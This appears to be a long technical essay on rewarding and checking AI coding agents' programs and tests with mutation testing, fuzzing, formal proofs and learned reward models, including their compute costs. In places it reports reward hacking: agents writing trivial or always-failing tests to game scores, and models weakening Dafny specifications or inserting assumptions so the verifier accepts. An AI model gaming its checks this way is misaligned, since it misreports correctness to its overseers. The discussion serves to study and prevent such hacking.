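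Suppose `split_batches` has two negatives. One is a variant that skips the first batch, and the other is a program from another attempt that drops partial batches. The table leaves out E and P.

| Agent's program | Agent's test | Negatives killed | Honesty | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Five items, expects three batches | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Correct | Four items, expects two batches | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
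| Correct | Five items, expects two batches | 1 of 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Drops partial batches | Five items, expects three batches | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Drops partial batches | Five items, expects two batches | 1 of 2 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows correct the problem with the plain mutation score. A test that exposes the agent's own bug now gets full marks for V, and a test that expects the buggy behavior gets zero.

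Wang and colleagues, who trained separate models for code and tests in Code-A1, warn that a single model doing both jobs will write trivial tests for its own programs to pass. The model has that incentive when its programs are rewarded for passing its own tests. Here, programs are rewarded for passing the trusted tests, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests.

The ordering applies to rewards but not to GRPO's advantages. If all six patches for a report are wrong, the attempt with the best test still gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces its wrong patch along with its test.

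The honesty penalties also look too small. A test that calls the function and then always fails kills every negative and earns the bonus, so V is 1.50 before any penalty. The penalty applies only if the patch is correct, and it lowers V to 1.25, which is still more than the honest four-item test gets in the table. Mohsin and colleagues write that the honesty term keeps such a test from looking discriminating, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Their agent evidently didn't learn this trick, because its tests accepted more correct fixes after training than before. Even so, it would be safer to run every test on a reference fix and give no credit for kills if the test fails on that fix.

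### Dividing the credit among assertions

In a test with ten assertions, two may account for most of the kills. For each killed negative, Mohsin and colleagues divide one unit of credit equally among the assertions that detected it. They can weight the credit by the kind of fault, and they then scale the totals so that the assertions' shares add up to 1.

Suppose a test for `split_batches` makes three assertions about four items, five items and a size of −1. There are three negatives with equal weights:

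| Negative | Detected by | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the first batch | Four items, five items | 0.5 |
| Drops partial batches | Five items | 1 |
| Guard deleted | Size −1 | 1 |

The five-item assertion gets 1.5 of the 3 units, or a share of 0.50. The assertion about a size of −1 gets 0.33, and the redundant four-item assertion gets 0.17. These shares don't depend on the order of the assertions, whereas MIST-RL and Ockhamareto give credit to the first test that kills a mutant.

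If the attempt has a positive advantage A, each token in an assertion with share s receives

A + β × A × s,

where β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus applies only if the patch is correct or the test kills every negative. All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage.

Giving the bonus to the right assertions seems to matter. The tests' precision was 38.4% without the bonus and 41.7% with it. Spreading the same bonus evenly over the assertions gave 38.0%, and shuffling it among them gave 31.5%.

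An assertion can earn this credit even if it also rejects correct programs. For example, an assertion that requires exact batches catches programs that lose an item, but it can also reject a correct program that divides the items more evenly. In a further experiment, Mohsin and colleagues penalized each assertion for rejecting correct alternatives. The share of correct alternatives that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the share of wrong fixes they rejected rose slightly, from 87.4% to 88.0%. This version looks better on every measure they report, although their other results all use the original credit.

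### What the training achieved

The agent first learned from 5,061 example attempts on 230 bug reports, then trained with GRPO. Mohsin and colleagues tested it on 270 other reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects.

| Training | Bugs fixed in one attempt | Precision of the tests | Correct alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 35.2% | 26.8% | 60% |
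| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% | 64% |
| Reward for patches and tests | 40.7% | 38.4% | 72% |
| Same, with credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% | 78% |

Rewarding only correct patches produced more than half of the improvement in bug fixing. The full system fixed 3.4 percentage points more bugs than training with that reward alone, or about nine more out of 270, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

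The evidence for better tests is stronger. The tests accepted 27.0% of wrong fixes before training and 12.6% after, compared with 22.0% when training rewarded only correct patches. Before GRPO, the median test had no assertions, so it could reject a fix only through an uncaught error. Afterwards it had 11 assertions and was nine lines shorter.

A precision of 41.7% means that most of the fixes the tests accepted were wrong. This is partly because only about one in ten fixes in the evaluation was correct, judging by the published rates. If half had been correct, the same tests would have had a precision of about 86%.

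Better tests also helped in choosing among fixes. Using the trained agent's tests to choose among the original model's fixes raised the share of bugs fixed from 31.9% to 36.5%.

Removing the mutants from the full system lowered the share of bugs fixed from 43.0% to 38.1%, the largest drop from removing any one component. That run rewarded tests only for consistency with the agent's own work, and it fixed slightly fewer bugs than the run with no reward for tests (39.6%). Counting crashes as kills lowered the share of bugs fixed to 39.6% and precision to 33.0%. Giving correct patches less weight in the reward raised precision to 43.2% but lowered the share of bugs fixed to 38.9%, which supports prioritizing the program in the reward.

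The agent never trained on the 270 reports, but Mohsin and colleagues had used them to study how agents fail while developing the method, so results on other benchmarks are important. GRPO raised the share of bugs fixed from 24.2% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench and from 15.7% to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro the tests' precision improved only from 21.0% to 24.7%, so the gain in testing carried over less well there.

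The method also needs trusted tests throughout training, although the trained agent can work without them. The tests determine whether the patch is correct, which variants are negatives and whether the honesty penalty applies.

### CoHarden

Tan and colleagues' own system, CoHarden, tries to separate the test from the program without any trusted tests. It doesn't change the model's weights. The agent first writes a test from the bug report and may not edit the program until it has finished. It then works on the fix and the test together, for up to five rounds:

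1. The agent writes a fix and a revised test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the fix.
2. A model makes up to 12 wrong variants of the fix. Some hide the symptom, repair only part of the bug or handle only the tested input, and others substitute similar but incorrect behavior.
3. CoHarden runs the new test and the previous one on every variant, and calculates the share that the new test accepts but the previous test rejects.
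4. If that share is above 20%, CoHarden restores the original test, keeps the fix and shows the agent the variants that got through. If it is 20% or less and the test has changed, the process ends.

With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden fixed 69.4% of the 433 bugs, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote the fix and the test together. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78.7% and 70.8%. Five rounds of self-revision with GPT-5-mini reached 63.8%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

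CoHarden fixed fewer bugs when either part of its method was removed: 62.4% without the early test and 61.0% without the later rounds. A test written before the fix is less likely to copy the fix's mistakes, but it may be too lenient. The later rounds can make a sound test stricter, but they don't seem able to correct one based on a misunderstanding.

In the `split_batches` example, if the original and revised tests both expect two batches from five items, both reject the variant that rounds up, and CoHarden finds nothing wrong. Comparing the tests is also uninformative when the original accepts almost everything, because the revised test can hardly be more lenient. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the fix and the test can still come to share the same error, and suggest this is one reason the gains level off after the third round.

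### How good agents' own tests are today

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured the tests that current agents add when they fix bugs. They collected patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot command-line agent and kept only those that passed the benchmark's tests. They injected 1,962 rule-based mutants into the patched code for 271 bug reports.

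| Tests | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests were worth keeping because they killed 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. They killed 73.2% of mutants in code that the fix needed, but only 31.2% in code that the agent could have left out.

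These figures probably overstate how well the agents test their programs. The mutation experiment covered only patches that changed both the program and its tests, so it left out attempts in which the agent wrote no tests. Every patch had also passed the benchmark's tests, so there was usually no bug that the agent's tests could have wrongly treated as correct behavior. The results show how well the agents' tests catch mistakes introduced later into a working program, but not how often they would catch mistakes in a new one.

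The order in which agents work gives some reason for concern about new programs. Goel and colleagues could trace the timing for 5,439 patches that included test changes. The agent wrote all its tests after the last necessary change to the program in 52.0% of them, and it wrote a test before that change in only 16.7%. Only 8.7% of the patches had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. GPT-6 Astra was an exception at 38.2%, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.5%.

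## Faults that neither method finds

The best result a careful agent can get is a program that survives every fuzzed input and tests that kill every mutant. The program can still have faults, because both methods use finite samples and some faults affect neither score.

### What a clean record proves

The limit that Mohsin and colleagues applied to mutants also works for fuzzed inputs. If a program passes N independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate f is

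f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N, the limit is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 0.3% after a thousand clean inputs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. It was 31% for 8 mutants and 8.9% for 32, so a clean mutation record usually leaves much more uncertainty than a clean fuzzing record.

The version of `split_batches` that stops after 97 batches fails on 0.2% of inputs, so the 0.3% limit on the failure rate doesn't rule it out. The limit also applies only to the distribution that produced the inputs, so it doesn't cover negative sizes if the fuzzer never generates them.

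As with mutants, the limit no longer holds if the agent has revised its work to pass the same inputs. Training also tests many programs, and some faulty ones will pass by chance. Of 1,000 programs that each fail on 0.3% of inputs, about 50 would pass a test of 1,000 random inputs.

### Residual risk in coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks the assumption of independence, because every input that reaches new code changes the distribution of later ones.

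Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows a different approach from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching new species can expect to find more, and so can a fuzzer that keeps reaching new code. The quantity of interest is the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug that testing has not yet found. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, bound it like this:

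residual risk ≤ probability of something new ≤ expected number of new things.

Fuzzing can discover new code locations and new bugs. The usual estimate of the probability that the next input reaches a new location is the number of locations that exactly one input has reached, divided by the number of inputs so far. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented this estimator while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers.

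The estimate can be far too high, because one input may reach a thousand new locations at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, this happens on the 100th input and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as a limit on a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one location no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

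In one real run, a fuzzer tested the font library FreeType for 24 hours. At the end, 425 code locations had each been reached by only one input, and 59 inputs accounted for all of them. The fuzzer then ran as many inputs again as in the first 24 hours, and 58 of them reached new code. Across eight programs, the new estimator's median error was one fifth of the old estimator's.

Those runs had coverage guidance turned off. With it on, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the ordinary estimators instead put the risk much too low, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the seed pool improves. One of their remedies is to make a separate estimate for each seed and weight it by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. Lee and Böhme combined this with their own way of counting and reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

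These estimates suit large programs, where an unknown bug is often in code that no input has reached. They are less suitable for a three-line tool. A thousand random inputs reach every location in the loop of the 97-batch version many times, so no location is reached exactly once. In that case Lee and Böhme count one anyway to avoid an estimate of zero, which here gives 0.1%, half the true failure rate. For small tools it is safer to finish with a batch of independent inputs and use the simple limit, even if the training fuzzer was coverage-guided.

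### Code that the inputs rarely reach

Suppose the agent leaves a debugging branch in `split_batches` that returns an empty list when the size is exactly 4,096. If the fuzzer picks sizes uniformly at random from 1 to 10,000, a thousand inputs have about a 10% chance of including 4,096. Coverage guidance hardly helps, because a size of 4,095 takes the same path as a size of 5. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes research on such "fuzz blockers", which make coverage level off.

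A tool that works out which input values lead down each path would quickly find the debugging branch. A report of lines that never ran would at least show where to look. Mutating the agent's own program would also help, because any mutants in the debugging branch would survive. Mutating a reference program would not expose the branch, because the reference doesn't contain it.

Sometimes the fuzzer never calls the faulty function. Lee and Böhme chose the compression library zlib and five other programs because none had crashed in its first billion fuzzed inputs. But 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, an audit of zlib, lists a memory overflow in a legacy version of one function, an infinite loop in a checksum function, and a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of parallel operations). Comparing the library's public functions with those the fuzzer calls would show which ones it misses.

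### Earlier calls, stored data and outside services

So far, each fuzzed input has been a single call to a function that remembers nothing. Many useful tools are different. Suppose an agent builds `send_batches`, which splits a list, uploads each batch to a server, and saves its position in a file so that it can resume after a crash. It could have any of these faults:

| Source of the fault | Example | Check that would reveal it |
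|---|---|---|
| Sequence of calls | The second call resumes from the first call's position and skips part of a new list | Generate sequences of calls and compare the results with a simple model of the correct state |
| Stored data | A position file from an older version crashes the new one | Start tests with old, damaged and missing files |
| Concurrency | Two copies read the same position and both upload the third batch | Run copies in parallel and vary the order of their steps |
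| Outside service | The server stores a batch but its reply gets lost, so the tool uploads the batch again | Use a simulated server that delays and drops replies |

A harness that resets everything before each input makes failures easy to reproduce, but it hides the first two faults. Liang and colleagues list database state, credentials and cleanup among the things a test may have to set up. A fuzzer for such a tool has to vary that setup as well as the arguments.

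Mutation testing can help if the agent has already written the relevant code. For example, suppose a program saves its position in a list and has a line that clears it at the end of the list. Deleting that line creates a mutant that only a test with two calls can kill. If the agent never wrote that line, mutation testing can't create this mutant.

### Missing features and misunderstood requests

Mutants can't expose a missing feature directly, because they alter only code that exists. Suppose the request for `send_batches` also requires it to log every failed upload, and the agent omits the logging. Tests that never check the log can still kill every mutant of the program. A fuzzer that compares only return values won't detect the omission either. A reference program that has the feature solves part of the problem, since deleting its logging code produces a useful mutant. Without a reference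 program, the best check is to list every requirement in the request and link each to an assertion, a practice Liang and colleagues recommend.

Neither method can find a misunderstanding of the request that the program, its tests and the reference program all share. Suppose the request says "at most 100 per batch" and means 100 kilobytes, but everyone reads it as 100 items. All three then agree on every input, and both scores are perfect. More inputs or mutants won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to ask the person who made the request, or try the tool on the real server with large items.

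### Slow, unreadable or intrusive programs

A program can return the right answer but run too slowly to be useful. One version of `split_batches` might copy the rest of the list after taking each batch. This is fine for 100 items, but splitting a million items into batches of one makes about 500 billion item copies. The program would pass a fuzzer that uses short lists and a generous time limit, and mutation testing would treat a slow variant of a fast program as equivalent. Timing the program on lists of increasing length would show that doubling the length roughly quadruples the running time.

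Readability affects neither score. If an agent calls the batch size `total` and writes the function as one nested expression, the next agent to edit the function may misread it. A style checker finds some of these problems, and a reviewer who tries to explain or modify the code will find more.

Both methods can also miss unwanted side effects. A version of the tool that leaves a temporary file behind on every call returns the correct batches until the disk fills up. A sandbox can record the tool's file writes and network connections, and comparing that record with what the task allows would reveal the problem.

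### Rewards from proofs

The main alternative to sampling inputs is to prove that a program is correct. A verifier checks the program against a specification, a formal statement of what it must guarantee. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, the specification includes preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which must be true when the program finishes. The verifier turns these into logical statements called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one.

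For `split_batches`, one postcondition would be that joining the batches gives back the original list. The version that stops after 97 batches can't satisfy it, even if a fuzzer would rarely catch the fault. But a correct program can also fail verification, because the solver often needs hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. So a failed proof is weaker evidence of a bug than a failing input.

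Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a verifier to train models with GRPO. The model receives a fixed specification and has to write both the program and the hints. Obligations fall into five categories, such as postconditions and safety. If a category has N obligations and e of them fail, its score is (N − e)/N, or 0 if that is negative. The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores, with a weight of 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for loop facts and termination. Apart from some small deductions, the reward is

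The reward is Ω, plus 2 if the whole program verifies honestly, minus 1 if the model changed the specification, and minus 3 if it told the verifier to assume something it should have proved.

Suppose the specification for `split_batches` has two postconditions and two safety obligations. A program that fails only one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. A complete proof scores 3. A model that weakens the postcondition until its program verifies scores at most 0.

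The penalties were necessary because 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on the model, failed the check for cheating at the start of training on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs. The share fell to nearly zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters. In one attempt, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model inserted an assumption and the verifier accepted the program.

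Training with partial credit raised the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that the largest model completed from 66.1% to 93.5% (82 to 116 of 124). With a reward of 1 for a full proof and 0 otherwise, the model completed only 71.0%. Partial credit helped much more here than in the experiments that rewarded a program's test pass rate. This may be because a proof obligation corresponds to a requirement or a step in the proof, whereas the pass rate depends on how many inputs a fault affects. The 93.5% and 71.0% figures come from each run's best checkpoint on the held-out tasks, so both are probably a little high, but this doesn't explain such a large difference. The four smaller models gained only 8 to 13 percentage points.

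The evidence from real software is less clear. In a second experiment, the agent had to fix a reported bug in a Python project and write a small verified program that models the correct behavior. It fixed 72.5% of 109 held-out bugs, up from 59.6%. The reward also included the project's hidden tests, and every run included the proof, so the experiment doesn't show how much the proof contributed. In a similar run without a second model to help with proofs, the share of bugs fixed showed no clear upward trend.

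The verifier checked only the model of the behavior, while tests checked the actual fix. At the end of the main run, 87.2% of attempts had a verified model and 72.5% fixed the bug, so at least 14.7% had a verified model but did not fix the bug.

A proof covers all inputs, but it shows only that the program meets the written specification. If the specification for `split_batches` required only that no batch exceed `size`, a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. *MutDafny* (2025) gives a similar example and cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them caused by incorrect or incomplete specifications. Misunderstanding a request can lead to a wrong specification as easily as a wrong test. The slow version of `split_batches` would also satisfy any specification that doesn't limit its running time.

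Mutation can help find weak specifications. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a verifier accepted a specification that required nothing of a function that swaps the case of letters. That specification got a mutation score of 0.09, while an exact one got 0.94. *SpecRL* (2026) instead mutates outputs and measures the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. If a program should split five items into groups of up to 2, a good specification should reject `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`, which omits the fifth item. This method depends on the choice of wrong outputs, just as a mutation score depends on the choice of mutants. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a specification for filtering odd numbers passed mutation testing even though it didn't require the numbers to stay in order, but a few ordinary test assertions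 exposed the gap.

Fuzzing can also find bugs after a proof. Kim Morrison and the coding agent Claude Code built a compression library in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) recounts how they proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for every input under one gibibyte. In 105 million runs, a fuzzer found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a way to make an unverified part of the library stop responding. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that it also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof assumed was correct.

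## What the scoring costs in computation

It is practical to run one compression library 105 million times, but not to run every program that a model writes in training that many times. The training code scores hundreds of programs or test suites at each step, and expensive GPUs may sit idle until the scoring finishes.

### The cost of one training step

For a mutation score, the number of runs is

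runs = tasks × suites per task × mutants × tests per suite.

The scoring time is the number of test runs times the seconds per run, divided by the number of workers (processes that run tests in parallel). Suppose a step has 32 tasks with eight suites each, 100 mutants per task, five tests per suite, and runs of 0.1 seconds. That makes 128,000 runs, or 12,800 seconds of work, which 128 workers finish in 100 seconds.

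Fuzzing runs each program once per input, so 256 programs with 1,000 inputs each need 256,000 runs. These runs can be much faster, because a fuzzer can call a function many times without restarting Python. At a millisecond each, they take two seconds on the same workers.

Hangs greatly increase these times. If 1% of inputs make each program hang and the time limit is five seconds, each program takes about 51 seconds, 50 of them spent waiting. The step then takes 102 seconds instead of two. A program that hangs on every input would occupy a worker for 83 minutes. Mutants can also hang, and if three of the 100 mutants hang on all five tests, they account for 75 of the 123.5 seconds that each suite takes.

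### Measured costs

Even ordinary tests require noticeable computation. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward based on running tests roughly doubled training time for their two left-to-right models (2.06 and 1.93 times), compared with rewards that only check the format or parse the code. Using Pylint added almost no time. For the two diffusion models, which generate programs slowly anyway, running tests changed total training time by less than 10%.

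Computing a mutation score means running the tests again for every mutant. Huang and colleagues used the same batch as in the example, 32 tasks with eight suites each, and ran 128 workers per training node. Their 4-billion-parameter model trained for 240 steps in about 18 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 270 seconds per step. Running tests and mutants took about 60% of that time, roughly 160 seconds per step. If the GPUs were idle during that work, the idle time made up about 86 of the run's 144 A100-hours. The whole study used about 15,000 A100-hours, including about 5,900 for the main runs of the three model sizes.

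Huang and colleagues kept these figures down by building each task's mutants once and reusing them for every suite, which cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to about one. At 110 seconds per suite, scoring a step's 256 suites would have taken about 220 seconds, even with 128 scored at a time.

The evaluation also left out functions with more than 500 mutants to keep the running time manageable. Longer functions usually have more mutants, so the published scores may not hold for long functions.

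### Fewer runs with the same mutants

If a failing test reduces the reward to 0, running each suite on the reference program first makes it possible to skip the mutants for any suite that fails. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, only 6.34% of an untrained model's suites were fully correct, so this check would have avoided about 94% of the mutant runs. It avoids fewer runs as the model improves, and it doesn't work with rewards that give partly correct suites credit for killing mutants.

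Once a test has killed a mutant, the remaining tests don't need to run on it. If each test kills half of the mutants still alive, five tests on 100 mutants need about 194 runs instead of 500. The mutation score stays the same, but the kill matrix records only the first test to kill each mutant. That is enough to compute Ockhamareto's credit for each test, but the training code can't use the fairer measure of redundancy, which requires knowing which mutants only one test can kill.

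A test also can't kill a mutant if it never runs the changed line. The training code can record which lines each test runs on the original program, then skip the mutants on other lines for that test. For `split_batches`, the test with a size of −1 stops at the guard, so it doesn't need to be run on any mutant of the last line. Skipping mutants this way saves the most computation in large tools. It can miss kills if the changed line runs when Python loads the file, before the test starts, or if a test takes different paths on different runs.

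*WITNESS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older way to reduce computation, called weak mutation. It stops a run right after the changed statement and counts a kill if the program's state already differs from the original's. This makes a poor reward because the run ends before the test's assertions, so a test that asserts nothing could earn the full reward.

The other method, called mutant schemata, puts many mutants into one program and selects one with a variable:

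```python
def split_batches(items, size):
    if size < 1 and MUTANT != 1:             # mutant 1: guard deleted
        raise ValueError("size must be at least 1")
    start = 1 if MUTANT == 2 else 0          # mutant 2: range starts at 1
    return [items[i:i+size] for i in range(start, len(items), size)]
```

Python then loads the program and the tests once and changes `MUTANT` between runs. If starting Python takes 0.09 of the 0.1 seconds, the 100-second step shrinks to about ten seconds. However, if one mutant damages a file or a shared list, that damage may make a test fail on the next mutant, and the test would be wrongly credited with a kill.

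### Fewer mutants and fewer tests

Sampling mutants at random gives the right score on average but can hide rare faults. Suppose two suites for `split_batches` differ only in a test for partial batches, and only one of the 100 mutants exposes the difference. A random sample of 20 leaves out that mutant 80% of the time, and the suites then get the same reward. If a new sample is drawn for each group, about a fifth of groups will include the mutant, whereas a single fixed sample might never include it.

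Dropping some mutation operators also reduces computation. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies mutation to agents themselves, whose behavior varies from run to run, so each mutant needs repeated trials. Its example keeps 30% of the operators and stops the trials on each mutant as soon as the result is statistically clear, which halves the number of trials. Together these reduce computation by 85%. But dropping an operator removes one kind of fault from every task. Sampling 30% of the mutants from each operator would save about as much computation without this bias.

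Having a model pick the most promising mutants can miss faults. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026) tested this kind of selection with budgets of 2% and 5% of all mutants. On 1,692 small C programs, the top-ranked mutants left out the faulty line in about half of the cases, because most of them were on a few lines. On larger programs, the selection could reveal fewer faults than random sampling. The paper proposes taking the best mutant from each line before taking a second from any line, which is easy to implement in a small tool.

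People avoid running every test against every mutant because it takes so much computation. In the same study, building this full kill matrix for those C programs' 1.76 million mutants took 8,009 CPU-days, or about six and a half CPU-minutes per mutant.

Limiting the number of tests also reduces computation. When Zhu and colleagues had CodeRM-8B write 20 tests per problem, the first five typically accounted for over 85% of the suite's mutation score. Running only those five would save three quarters of the runs. But some functions need more than ten tests, and with a limit of five, a sixth test that finds a new fault gets no reward.

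### When to stop fuzzing

With an all-or-nothing reward, the fuzzer can stop at the first failure. The version of `split_batches` that drops partial batches fails on 70.4% of valid inputs, so the fuzzer needs an average of 1.4 inputs to reject it, instead of 1,000. A correct program still has to be run on all 1,000, so the saving shrinks as training produces more correct programs. The fuzzer can't stop early when the reward is the survival rate, because calculating that rate requires every verdict.

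A limit on the total time per program, such as DIFUZZI's 60 seconds, keeps hangs from using too much time, but it also means that slow programs are tested on fewer inputs. A program that takes 0.1 seconds per input would be tested on 600 inputs instead of 1,000. If it had a fault affecting 0.2% of inputs, the fuzzer would catch it about 70% of the time instead of 86%, so the model could benefit from writing slow code. Counting every input that the program didn't reach as a failure removes this advantage. The task description should then state the time limit, because a correct but slow program will lose reward.

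Yang and colleagues tried budgets of 2 to 90 seconds per program. The number of bugs found leveled off once the total passed about 100 minutes for 576 programs, or roughly ten seconds each. SAFuzz also moves on to the next program when the fuzzer has reached no new code for a while. That rule suits large programs better than small tools. Two inputs can cover every branch of `split_batches`, so the fuzzer might stop before it has tried a partial batch.

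Running faster checks before fuzzing can save nearly as much time as the checks take. Yang and colleagues' unit tests took 68.6 minutes, but removing the programs that failed them cut the fuzzing time from 141.3 minutes to about 80. The combination took only 4.8% longer than fuzzing alone and found 41 more buggy programs. The checks have to be accurate, though, because an incorrect test can reject a correct program before the fuzzer runs it. On average, 21% of the generated unit tests for each problem expected the wrong output.

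Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to all of training. They first rewarded format, then syntax, Pylint and finally tests, adding each one when the average reward passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 90.2% on HumanEval and 30.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 91.5% and 29.1% when the reward came from tests throughout. These differences are small enough to be noise, so delaying the compute-heavy test reward seems to have done little harm.

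### Predicting the score without running anything

Running no tests at all would save the most computation. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a source file, its existing tests and one new test, then predict whether the new test will run correctly, whether it will increase coverage, and whether it will kill more mutants. A larger model in the study made all its predictions in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

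The predictions had an average F1 score of 0.69, with 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutants. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Most scores were lower on newer projects with tests written by current models. RM-RF estimated that 27% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests were useful, when the true figure was 8%. For GPT-5's tests, the estimate was 33% and the true figure was 36%.

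To see what this error rate means for a reward, let J be the share of good answers that a checker approves minus the share of bad answers that it approves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with GRPO and random errors, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if J is positive, learns nothing if it is 0, and gets worse if it is negative.

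An F1 score doesn't determine J. If half of the tests are useful and RM-RF makes both kinds of error equally often, an F1 of 0.63 gives a J of 0.63 − 0.37, or 0.26. On the same tests, a model that approved everything would have a higher F1 for its approvals, 0.67, but a J of 0. Bruches and colleagues haven't yet tried using RM-RF as a reward, and they should report both error rates before anyone does.

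Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a J of 0.26 would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found this mostly true of random errors, although slower learning can lower final accuracy when the training budget is limited. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 14.6% to 16.0% with a J of 0.3 and 20.8% with correct rewards.

A more serious problem is that RM-RF's errors are systematic. It is especially poor at detecting tests with missing dependencies or duplicate definitions, and a model in training could learn to write such tests. Gupta and Joshi found that systematic wrong approvals can make training stall or collapse. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly approved answers because of the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. RM-RF therefore looks more useful as a filter, with the real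 tests and mutants run on every suite it approves. This would correct its wrong approvals but not its wrong rejections.

*CodeScaler* (2026) reports that training with a learned reward, from a model that scores programs without running them, gave better results than training with rewards based on execution. When used to choose among finished programs, the model took a tenth as long as unit tests. A learned reward can plausibly beat a weak set of tests, but these results don't show that it would beat a good fuzzer.

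Predicting which tests kill which mutants can take longer than running the mutants. Lu and colleagues found this in several experiments with MutationBERT, a neural network that makes such predictions. Their own system uses decision trees and was about 1,700 times faster on average.

### Tokens for model-written mutants

There seem to be no published figures for what model-written mutants cost in a training run, so the prices here are assumptions. If each mutant takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at $1 and $5 per million, it costs 0.4 cents. Making 100 new mutants for each of 32 tasks would then cost $12.80 per step. Running them would take 12,800 seconds of worker time, or about $0.18 at $0.05 an hour. Eight GPUs waiting for the results would add about $0.44 at $2 an hour each.

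Generating the mutants therefore costs about 20 times as much as running them, even when the running cost includes the idle GPUs. Writing separate mutants against each of the eight suites would raise the token cost to about $102 per step. A reasoning model that works through every test in its chain of thought would use many more tokens.

The cost gap between rule-based and model-written mutants is smaller per useful fault. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment on HumanEval, mutmut made about 22 mutants for every confirmed fault, while Gemini made 1.1. At the assumed prices, running 22 rule-based mutants on eight suites of five tests costs about 0.12 cents, and 1.1 model-written mutants cost about 0.44 cents in tokens. Using a few model-written mutants, such as the eight variants per fix that Mohsin and colleagues used, is more realistic than using a hundred.

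### The price of changing the inputs and mutants

The design that uses the least computation gives each task one fixed pool of mutants and one fixed set of fuzzed inputs. The training code builds the mutants once, stores the reference program's outputs, and can reuse the score if the model writes the same program again. This design is also the easiest to overfit, because the checks are the same every time a task comes up.

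The risk that a model memorizes a task's mutants depends on how often tasks repeat. Huang and colleagues trained for 240 steps, using 7,680 tasks from a collection of about 10,500, so most tasks probably came up no more than once. A model can't memorize a task's mutants after seeing the task once, but it can still learn which kinds of fault the edit rules produce. If training made many passes over a few hundred tasks, the model could also memorize the mutants.

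Most of the protection adds little computation. With fresh random seeds, the reference program must run on the new inputs too, so each group of eight programs needs nine sets of runs instead of eight, an increase of 12.5%. Drawing a new sample of 100 rule-based mutants from a larger prebuilt pool adds no runs. A second fuzzer can share the same budget of 1,000 inputs. The model in Yang and colleagues' system usually wrote a fuzzing harness in under 20 seconds.

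New model-written mutants are the exception, because the developer pays for tokens again at every refresh. Eight new mutants per task would cost about $1 per step at the assumed prices, or $246 over 240 steps. A developer who can't afford that could generate a larger pool once and draw a few mutants from it each time, although the pool would contain only the kinds of fault its model produced.
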